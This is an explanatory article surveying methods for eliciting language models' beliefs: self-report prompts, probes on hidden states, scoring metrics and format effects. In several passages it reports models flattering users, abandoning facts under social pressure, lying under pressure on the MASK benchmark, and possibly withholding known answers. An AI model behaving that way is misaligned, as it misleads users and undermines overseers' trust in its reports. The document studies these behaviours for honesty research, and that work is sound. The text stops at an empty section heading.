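# Eliciting Language Models' Beliefs About Truth: Self-Report Prompts and Hidden-State Probes

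## What it means for a language model to believe a statement

A large language model is a program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Researchers often also want to know whether a model takes a particular statement to be true, takes it to be false, or has too little to go on. They can ask the model, which gives a self-report, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort statements using only the numbers the model computes internally. The two methods sometimes disagree, and a disagreement is hard to interpret without some account of what it means for such a program to take a statement to be true.

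Much of the practical interest in models' beliefs concerns honesty, because distinguishing a lie from a mistake requires evidence about what the model took to be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates and then justifies its recommendations. The model might rely on race or gender but give other reasons, and its justifications alone would not reveal this.

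### One statement through a chat model

A language model first splits the sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that "strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry", which largely explains why models have had trouble counting its r's. For simplicity, we will treat each word of the Riga sentence as one token.

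A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, has 32 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. In the sentence "Riga is in Latvia", for example, attention can add information about "Riga" to the vector at "in". A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, the hidden state at "Riga" contains no information about the word "Latvia" that follows.

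After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability, for every token in its vocabulary, that the token comes next. If the text stops at "The city of Riga is in", a good model might give "Latvia" a probability of 0.90 and "banana" almost zero. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, which are about −0.11 for 0.90 and −4.6 for 0.01. The log-probability of a continuation several tokens long is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. To write text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the computation again.

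A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model, which responds to requests, by training it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this training also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one reason not to take a self-report at face value. Most chat models also accept a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message.

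The model's output is one of two places to read a label. A researcher puts the Riga sentence into a question with numbered options, then reads either the model's text or the probabilities of the option numbers. Suppose the token for "true" gets 0.80, the token for "false" gets 0.05, the options that mean "unknown" get 0.10 between them, and the remaining 0.05 is spread over tokens that don't match any option. The self-report is then "true". If most of the probability is on tokens that don't match any option, the method abstains, which means it gives no usable label. This is different from giving the label "unknown".

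A researcher can also look for the belief in a hidden state, such as the one at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" after the 13th layer, by passing that state to a probe. The statement has no truth value until the country is named, so a probe that confidently returns "true" at the word "of" must be responding to something other than truth. A probe can work when the model has processed only the statement, whereas a self-report always includes a question about it.

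### Truth, support, saying and sincerity

Everyday talk about belief mixes four things. A statement may be true. What the model retained from training may support it. The model may output it. The model may also output it sincerely, as something it takes to be true, rather than as, for example, a quotation, a line in a play or a lie. For any two of these, one can hold without the other.

If a model's training didn't cover a subject, the model may have no support for or against a statement about it, even though the statement is true or false. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have encountered Bissau.

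Social pressure can lead a language model to assert something false. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk sixteen models out of five elementary facts without offering any counterevidence. Some models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user had established that the user and the model were friends and that friends trust each other.

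In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at first rejected the claim that the Earth is flat. The user then argued that the models relied on scientific authorities they could not check, and the models later produced the sentence "The Earth is flat." That argument was not about the Earth's shape, and a conversation does not alter what training stored in a model, so the natural reading is that what the models said changed while their support for the claim did not. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the expressed commitment changed, and leave the internal mechanism open. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between self-knowledge, which is recognising what one does and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying that knowledge faithfully.

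A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore raised in 1942 gives the clearest case of the difference between saying a sentence and sincerely asserting it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means presenting oneself as believing it, whereas reading the words aloud does not. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a story in which a pupil, Robin, reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that." The models called Robin's remark sensible more often than when she simply asserted it, by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. The same classroom setting raised the rate for a harmless control sentence by only 6 and 15 points. The models therefore distinguish asserting from reciting, at least in other speakers,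 although Zheng and colleagues also found that they seem to recall a rule about the paradox instead of working out Robin's state of mind. The result does not show whether a model is sincere when it says "Riga is in Latvia" itself.

The two remaining pairs are easiest to see in people. Someone who thinks Riga is in Estonia and says it is in Latvia to mislead is telling the truth insincerely. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which sincerity conflicts with support. A visitor to a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and many safe crossings, yet she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. If she says it will, she is sincere but goes against her own evidence. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs distinct from their support, and attempts at measurement mostly treat the two as the same.

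We judge what people believe partly by comparing what they say with what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this comparison isn't possible for a model that only converses, since everything it does is an utterance. If such a model asserts a statement and then its opposite, it is not obvious which should count as its belief. If a model also runs code or spends money, an observer can compare those actions with what it says.

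### A threshold for each label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels by support. Write K for what the model retained from training, φ for a statement and ¬φ for its negation. Then φ is

- true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- unknown if both fall short of their thresholds (their word for this label is "neither").

The example below applies the definition with both thresholds set to 0.7. The support figures are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up Staakess and Marbate so that no model could have learned about them.

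| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.95 | 0.03 | true |
| Riga is in Estonia | 0.04 | 0.92 | false |
| Bissau is in Congo | 0.25 | 0.60 | unknown |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.10 | 0.15 | unknown |

Lowering the threshold for "false" to 0.55 changes the Bissau statement's label from unknown to false, although the model has not changed. A label therefore always depends on both the model and the choice of thresholds.

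The two support columns do not add up to one, unlike the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose this deliberately, and they criticise earlier probes for assuming that support for a statement equals one minus support for its negation, which excludes cases where the model supports neither. However, the definition allows any thresholds above zero. If both were 0.4, a statement with support of 0.5 on each side would count as both true and false. Setting both thresholds above one half prevents this as long as the two supports never sum to more than one.

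The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe P(φ | K). Researchers instead score methods against an answer key of facts and hope that the model has learned them. Where the model has learned something false, a method that reads its belief correctly will disagree with the key and lose marks.

### Four standards for a belief representation

A probe may find a pattern in a model's hidden states that seems to mark statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for judging whether such a pattern counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual tools for measuring human belief don't work on models. Economists elicit beliefs by paying people for good forecasts, but a model cannot be paid. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit every hidden state, which they cannot do with a person.

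Accuracy requires the labels to be mostly correct on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, on the idea that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. A pattern that mislabels half of a list of well-known capitals fails. But an answer key can contain only settled matters, and on those "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by scientists", so a probe that passes could be tracking any of these properties.

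Coherence concerns how the labels fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite labels, a paraphrase should get the same label as the original, and the method should extend to compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training had included other negated sentences. The probes had therefore not found beliefs about what the sentences described. Coherence is also useful because a researcher can test it without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, and a model's labels should reflect that.

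Uniformity requires that one decoding rule work for all subjects, so a pattern that works for the sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities doesn't qualify. Without uniformity, a probe is of little help on questions whose answers are not already known, which are the interesting ones. A linear probe separates true statements from false ones along a direction in hidden-state space called the truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein cite mildly discouraging evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that this direction could differ even between city sentences with and without a "not". Herrmann and Levinstein treat meeting this standard as partly a matter of technique, because a better theory of where to look could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

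The fourth standard, use, requires that the model rely on the pattern in producing its output. Researchers can test this by editing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella, and the experimenter pushes its internal marking of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. The pattern meets the standard if the model now recommends a newspaper instead, and fails if it still recommends the umbrella. Some patterns found by probes do fail this test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states along the direction that one simple kind of probe had found. At the smaller of two strengths, the shift had a statistically significant effect specific to the correct answer in only 7 of 48 combinations of model and subject matter.

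None of the four standards requires a belief to last, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation. The flat-Earth dialogues suggest that this omission matters.

### Whether the word "belief" is justified

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences, and that predicting which words follow which is different from judging what is true. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes the stronger claim that meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. On that view, a model's self-report does not report anything, although readers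 can still gain knowledge from what models write. Another argument is that a model that believed "2 + 2 = 4" should keep saying so when a user insists otherwise. Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models gave up the claim under such pressure, though some newer models held out longer.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from prediction confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, and whether it does is an empirical question. Against the argument from unreliable behaviour, Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish competence from performance. The strawberry failure comes from the way text enters the model and shows little about its ability to reason. Humans also make systematic errors, and nobody concludes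 that they have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues think that people may attribute beliefs to models by default, subject to later correction, but they urge much more caution about consciousness. These replies are good, but they show only that the arguments against belief are inconclusive, not that any model has beliefs.

Measuring a model's beliefs may not require showing that they are beliefs in the full sense. Chalmers sets that question aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by using the term "quasi-beliefs". Measurement requires only a state that functions in some ways like a belief, above all by predicting what the model will do next. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for such a state in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party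 game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 differently framed questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, accounts for all 16 answers. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one group of answers put the other answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. It did much less well for weaker models. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on self-reports.

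Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. That seems right, but it matters little for measurement. Two other reservations matter more. First, Smolin and Wilder studied only outputs, so their finding does not show that a probe will find the same state in the hidden states. Second, the description fits strong models best, while much probing is done on small ones, such as the sixteen that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied, which have between about 3 and 15 billion parameters. Both reservations reflect a worry that Keeling and Street (2024) raise in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Even if models do have degrees of confidence, the techniques for measuring them may not track them, and a working definition of belief cannot show that they do.

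### Four scores

Researchers in this field often use four scores to evaluate methods for eliciting beliefs. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the answer key. A method can have high accuracy without distinguishing true statements from false ones. For example, on a list of 90 true and 10 false statements, a method that labels every statement true has an accuracy of 0.90.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of correct labels within each class and averaging the shares. A method that labels every statement true is right on all the true statements and wrong on all the false ones, so it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. With three labels, guessing scores one third.

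AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to methods that return a numerical score instead of a label. The curve plots the share of true statements labelled true against the share of false statements labelled true as the cut-off score changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Smolin and Wilder's measure extends this idea to answers with more than two values. A high AUROC does not guarantee usable labels, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the example by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would then label all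 five statements false.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, summarises a whole table of labels in one figure. Let A be the method's accuracy, and let E be the accuracy it would reach on average by dealing out the same mix of labels at random. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{A - E}{\sqrt{(1 - Q)(1 - R)}}$$

Q is the sum of the squared shares of the method's answers that went to each label, and R is the same sum for the answer key. A perfect method has an MCC of 1, and random labelling has an MCC of about 0. For example, a method that leans towards "false" might label 30 statements, ten of each kind, by answering "true" 10 times, "false" 16 times and "unknown" 4 times, and be right on 21. Then A is 0.70 and E is one third, so the numerator is about 0.367. Q is about 0.413 and R is one third, so the denominator is about 0.625 and the MCC is about 0.59. The MCC already accounts for guessing,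 so it doesn't need to be compared with a guessing rate of one third, as accuracy and balanced accuracy do.

A method can raise any of the four scores by abstaining on hard statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore report their probe's results with and without abstentions. When trained on city locations and tested on other subjects, the probe has an average MCC of 0.63 over all statements and 0.82 over those on which it does not abstain. For the models' self-reports, they multiply the MCC by the share of statements that received a label, so an MCC of 0.80 with a quarter of the statements unanswered becomes 0.60.

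## Asking the model to label a statement true, false or unknown

A self-report needs a question and a rule for turning the model's answer into a label. The question can be as simple as "Is Riga in Latvia?", but researchers use different rules, which can give the same statement different labels.

### From a written label to a stated confidence

The simplest method is to use the model's written answer as the label. This works with any model, including those available only through a chat window. It loses a lot of information, because the model will usually write "true" whether that token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The answer may also need interpreting. If the model writes "Most maps put Riga in Latvia", a person or a second model has to decide whether that means "true".

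If the developer makes token probabilities available, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the label tokens directly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) recommends listing the possible answers in the prompt, because a model that is sure of an answer still divides its probability between different wordings of it, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so its probability is no longer divided between wordings. In this format, the paper's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct.

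Kadavath and colleagues used this result to build P(True), which lets a model grade its own answer. The model first answers an open question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" The researcher then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives the "True" option. For a ready-made statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the researcher can skip the first step.

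The 2022 models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, partly because they tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the models already ranked their answers about as well as they could and that the examples corrected the probabilities they assigned. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped when the answers were short. For a question about the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model would then judge whether "James Monroe" was correct. The list probably helps because it shows the model how much its answers vary.

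Those results come from base models. The chat models that Kadavath and colleagues tried were badly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's token probabilities, largely fixed this. With two options, a temperature of T raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/T. The paper used a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. The adjustment doesn't change how the statements rank by probability, so it cannot raise the AUROC.

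P(True) has no token for "unknown", so a researcher who wants three labels has to set cut-offs, for example by treating values between 0.3 and 0.7 as unknown. But a value of 0.5 could mean that the model has no support for either side or strong support for both. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's two support figures would preserve that difference.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model assigns a probability to each number it could write. Suppose it gives "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "10%" a probability of 0.4. The most likely written answer is 90%, while the average over both answers is 58%. Neither figure has to match P(True) for the same statement. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They had hoped that worked examples would help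 the model a great deal on unfamiliar tasks, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and moved on to another method. Smolin and Wilder's more favourable results for stated probabilities came from much newer models.

### A prompt with six options

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assign "unknown" its own answer tokens. Their prompt presents a statement with six numbered options, and they read the model's probability for each number. Option 1 means the statement is correct, and option 2 means it is incorrect. Options 3 and 4 both count as "unknown", so they add the probabilities of those two.

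Options 5 and 6 are sanity checks. Option 5, for example, would mean that the statement is true, false and neither at once, which nobody who understood the question would choose. The method abstains if most of the probability falls on tokens other than the numbers 1 to 4, including 5 and 6, because the model has apparently not followed the instructions.

The table works through "The city of Bissau is in Congo" with invented probabilities.

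| Next token | Counts towards | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.08 |
| 2 | false | 0.36 |
| 3 | unknown | 0.24 |
| 4 | unknown | 0.18 |
| 5 | abstention | 0.03 |
| 6 | abstention | 0.01 |
| anything else | abstention | 0.10 |

The totals are 0.08 for true, 0.36 for false, 0.42 for unknown and 0.14 for abstention, so the label is "unknown". But the single most likely token is "2", so with the same prompt and model, the self-report would have been "false" if the researcher had let the model write its most likely answer.

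A base model might instead treat the prompt as a document to continue and put a probability of 0.70 on a line break or an ordinary word. Suppose it puts 0.04 on options 5 and 6 together, 0.15 on option 1, 0.05 on option 2, and 0.06 on options 3 and 4 together. The probability of abstention is then 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.74. "True" is the most likely of the remaining labels, but that means little if the model has not answered the question.

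The sanity checks would not detect a model that spread its probability evenly over the six numbers regardless of the wording. Such a model would give one sixth each to true and false, one third to unknown and one third to abstention. Since one third is not most of the probability, the method would return "unknown" for every statement. A lean towards "unknown" could therefore come from the format.

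Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the opposite bias in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, which chose "false" too often. They saw similar skews in other models, each of which tended to overuse one label. To see how a skew affects a label's reliability, suppose a model is given 100 true, 100 false and 100 unknown statements. It labels 95 of the false statements "false", along with 20 of the true ones and 55 of the unknown ones. It catches nearly all the false statements, but only 95 of its 170 "false" labels, or 56%, are right. If it also labels 78 true statements, 2 false ones and 3 unknown ones "true", 94% of its "true" labels are right, so they deserve far more trust than its "false" labels.

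Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Someone who concludes that the invented city of Staakess does not exist could fairly call a statement about its location false, but that answer is wrong according to the answer key.

### What an "unknown" answer can mean

A model may answer "unknown" because it lacks the fact, which is what the invented cities are meant to test, or because the statement is ambiguous or contested. "The city of Springfield is in Illinois" is true of one Springfield and false of many others, and well-read people still disagree about whether free will exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the third label also covers underspecified and contested claims, but they test it only with invented names, so their scores concern only missing facts.

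Researchers can often use the prompt to distinguish a fact the model doesn't know from a badly posed question. They can offer a separate option for each, or follow up by asking whether a well-informed person could answer the question as worded. The follow-up is mostly about the question, so the model can answer it without knowing much about itself.

Training can also make a model say "unknown" when it has an answer. If raters punished confident medical claims, a chat model might decline to label a statement about a drug even when it has good support for the statement. Training can just as easily bias a model toward answering when it doesn't know. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, attribute fabricated facts partly to training that rewards a model for always producing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) saw a related reluctance to reject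 the available answers when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and their largest model avoided the new option even when the prompt contained 20 worked examples.

Removing the "unknown" option is one way to check whether a model is too cautious. Suppose a model labels 200 statements unknown, half of them true and half false, and the researcher then makes it choose between "true" and "false". If it guessed every time, it would be right about 100 times. Suppose it is right 160 times instead. If we assume that it either has the answer or guesses with even odds, the share x of statements for which it had the answer satisfies x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.8, so x is 0.6. The test shows that many of the "unknown" labels were due to caution, but it doesn't identify which ones, because a lucky guess can't be distinguished from a remembered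 fact.

The same test does not rule out withholding, where a model has an answer but hides it, perhaps because its instructions or goals favour doing so. When forced to choose, such a model can guess at random and score the same as an ignorant model. The test reveals withholding only if the model gets too many answers wrong. A model that was right on 40 of the 200 statements would be so far below chance that it must have used the correct answers to avoid them.

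Asking the same question in different contexts can reveal some withholding. If a model answers when the question is neutral but becomes vague when the answer would embarrass its user, it had the answer and withheld it. This comparison can't detect withholding if the model also withholds the answer in the neutral context.

### Consistency as a test of belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, contains a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. Other prompts ask about it neutrally, to find out what the model believes when nothing pushes it to lie.

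Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times. For propositions with two possible answers, they add two indirect questions on related details. A second language model then classifies each response by the answer it commits to. This doesn't require the first model's private reasoning, which some developers hide. Citing "all scientific evidence" for an answer counts as committing to it, but reporting only what "some people say" does not. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the final results matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

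If the answers all agree, the model counts as holding the belief, even if the belief is false. If they conflict, or show that the model lacks the knowledge, the model counts as having "no belief". Vagueness under pressure is a separate category.

Asking a question three times and requiring the same answer sets a rough threshold on confidence. Suppose each answer is an independent draw and the model outputs "above 5%" with a probability of 0.8. All three answers would agree with a probability of 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 0.52, so the model would fail the check about half the time. With a probability of 0.95, it would pass 86% of the time. If the program always chose the most likely token, the three answers would always match, and only the related questions would test the model.

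The related questions are the better part of the design because they test for something closer to what we expect of a belief. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. This fits the idea that larger models have more stable beliefs, but a model that always makes the same unsupported guess could also pass.

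"No belief" is broader than "unknown". It also includes a model that gives a different answer each time and presumably one that refuses to commit for some other reason. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies. A model lies only when it contradicts a belief, so a model with no beliefs would get a perfect score.

Ren and colleagues' figures only loosely indicate how often the models of early 2025 failed to commit to an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, and no model they show was explicitly honest on more than 46%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded, refused or had no belief on at least 27%. This is not the rate at which it said "I don't know", because it includes evasions under pressure.

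### Whether a self-report draws on internal states

To label "Riga is in Latvia" true, a model needs a fact about the world but no information about itself. The label "unknown", when it means that the model lacks the fact, is a claim about the model, and it is correct only if the model did not retain the fact. A stated confidence is also a claim about the model when it is supposed to express how likely the model is to be right.

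Kadavath and colleagues studied the second kind of question with P(IK), the probability a model assigns to "I know the answer" before proposing one. They had the model answer each question 30 times, then trained it with an extra output layer to predict the share of correct answers. Because the estimate comes from this trained layer, P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a self-report. When the model was trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task.

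They also noted that such a predictor might learn how hard a question is in general, rather than what this particular model knows. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

This comparison anticipates the definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues. Under that definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that says "unknown" because a place name looks obscure does not meet this standard, since anyone can see that the name looks obscure. In the paper's experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature setting could appear to introspect under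 a looser definition while failing this one.

Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's probability was on one answer. Consistency is a property of the model, so these predictions reflect more than how hard the question looks. But a model whose confidence tracks consistency will also be confident when it is consistently wrong, so this training may not teach it to say "unknown" in those cases.

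The newest models also seem to be poor at judging their own abilities. In a quick experiment for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked current models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally underestimated their scores. Their estimates hardly changed when they could use the web and run code to test their abilities. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. If so, a model might say it doesn't know a fact because earlier models didn't know it.

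A more direct way to test introspection is to change a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding the pattern for a known concept to a model's hidden states, a procedure called concept injection. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sometimes reported that something was there and named the concept. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they can check the report, which they can't do when a model simply describes itself in conversation. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

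A model can deny an injection in such a test even when its hidden states contain traces of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied in its written answers that anything had happened. Kulveit then converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into token probabilities, as if each layer were the last, and found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The original denials were wrong, but the result does not imply that the model was hiding anything on purpose. Some "unknown" labels could likewise be wrong without the model hiding anything on purpose.

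Shiller (2026) is more sceptical in *LLM Introspection*, a review of a year of such experiments. He repeated existing set-ups on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. The most promising candidates are inside the leading companies, where outsiders cannot examine them, and he argues that researchers there need to show that their models differ. His conclusion carries more weight than any single positive result, though it concerns injected concepts, not reports of factual knowledge.

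Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested numerical self-reports against probes. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was. After each response, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, and averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. They removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued.

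The probes were read both before and after the question, unlike in earlier research. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. Where there was a clear positive relationship, those scores explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the scores at the point where the model began its answer. The question itself shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the same position after an ordinary user message.

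A question about the length of the previous response moved the scores just as far, so the effect is not specific to questions about mood. The simpler reading is that any question of this form changes the model's state, and the model produces its rating from that new state. The ratings did depend on the state. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the hidden states along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood. However, the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probe for another mood in only 9 of the 32, and larger models did no better.

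Martorell and Bianchi did not test factual statements. Results may differ for these, since a question cannot change what a model learned in training. But the model produces its label from a hidden state that comes after the question, while a probe on the statement alone uses one that comes before it. If the two labels differ, the question may be the cause.

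## How the response format changes the label and the score

The response format is how a researcher requests and reads a model's answer. It includes the options a prompt offers, their wording and order, and whether the model may reason or write freely before answering. Changing the format can raise or lower a model's score on the same questions by 15 points or more. Ideally, the label would stay the same, because changing the format doesn't change what the model learned in training.

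### Wording, numbering and long lists

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried three versions of their six-option prompt. The original asks whether the statement is correct, another asks whether it is true or false, and a third shuffles the option numbers. They found that small changes could skew the results, though they had expected the phrasing to matter little. On the city statements, shuffling seemed to lower the scores of chat models. On the word definitions, scores were similar across the three versions, except for the base Qwen models.

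Shuffling the options can also show whether a model is biased towards a label or an option number. Suppose a model picks "false" too often when it is option 2. If the model still picks "false" too often when it is option 1, it is biased towards the label. If it instead picks the new option 2 too often, it is biased towards the number.

Some models can't use the format at all. On the city statements, the base version of Mistral 7B had a Matthews correlation of 0.00, and the chat version had 0.44. A probe trained on the base model's hidden states reached 0.99, so the base model's score of 0.00 can't be due to a lack of geographic information.

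The style of the option labels may matter too. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, tested models from 2025 and earlier on questions with at least two correct options, all of which the model had to pick. On average, three models picked exactly the right set on 35.5% of questions when the options were numbered and 30.7% when they were lettered. Three models is a small sample, and an earlier study of ordinary multiple-choice questions found no significant difference between numbers and letters.

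Nearly all the models picked too few options. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, picked about 1.1 fewer per question than it should have. A researcher who lists twenty statements and asks which are true should therefore expect to miss some that the model would have called true if asked about each one separately. For the three models, stating how many options were correct raised the share of perfect answers from 33% to 54%. A prompt that went through the options one by one increased their shortfall from 0.25 options per question under the standard prompt to 0.64.

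### Leaning towards "true" or "false"

A model given only two options may favour one of them regardless of the question. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same problems in three formats: open questions, multiple-choice questions, and true-or-false questions about a proposed answer. They ran the tests in late 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they show the problem clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on 300 short deduction problems.

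| Model | Open question | Proposed answer is right | Proposed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 67.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 16.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3 | 99.3 | 19.0 |

Gemma accepted almost every statement as true, while GPT-3.5 rejected almost every one. Gemma would therefore score high and GPT-3.5 low on a test with only true statements, and the reverse would happen with only false statements. Their balanced accuracies are 59% for Gemma and 55% for GPT-3.5, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A test therefore needs both true and false statements, with a separate score for each.

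Song and colleagues also replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No", and they list word choice among the factors that influence performance. A model's lean toward one answer may change with the pair of words used, so a researcher who changes the words should measure it again.

### Offering options or asking for free text

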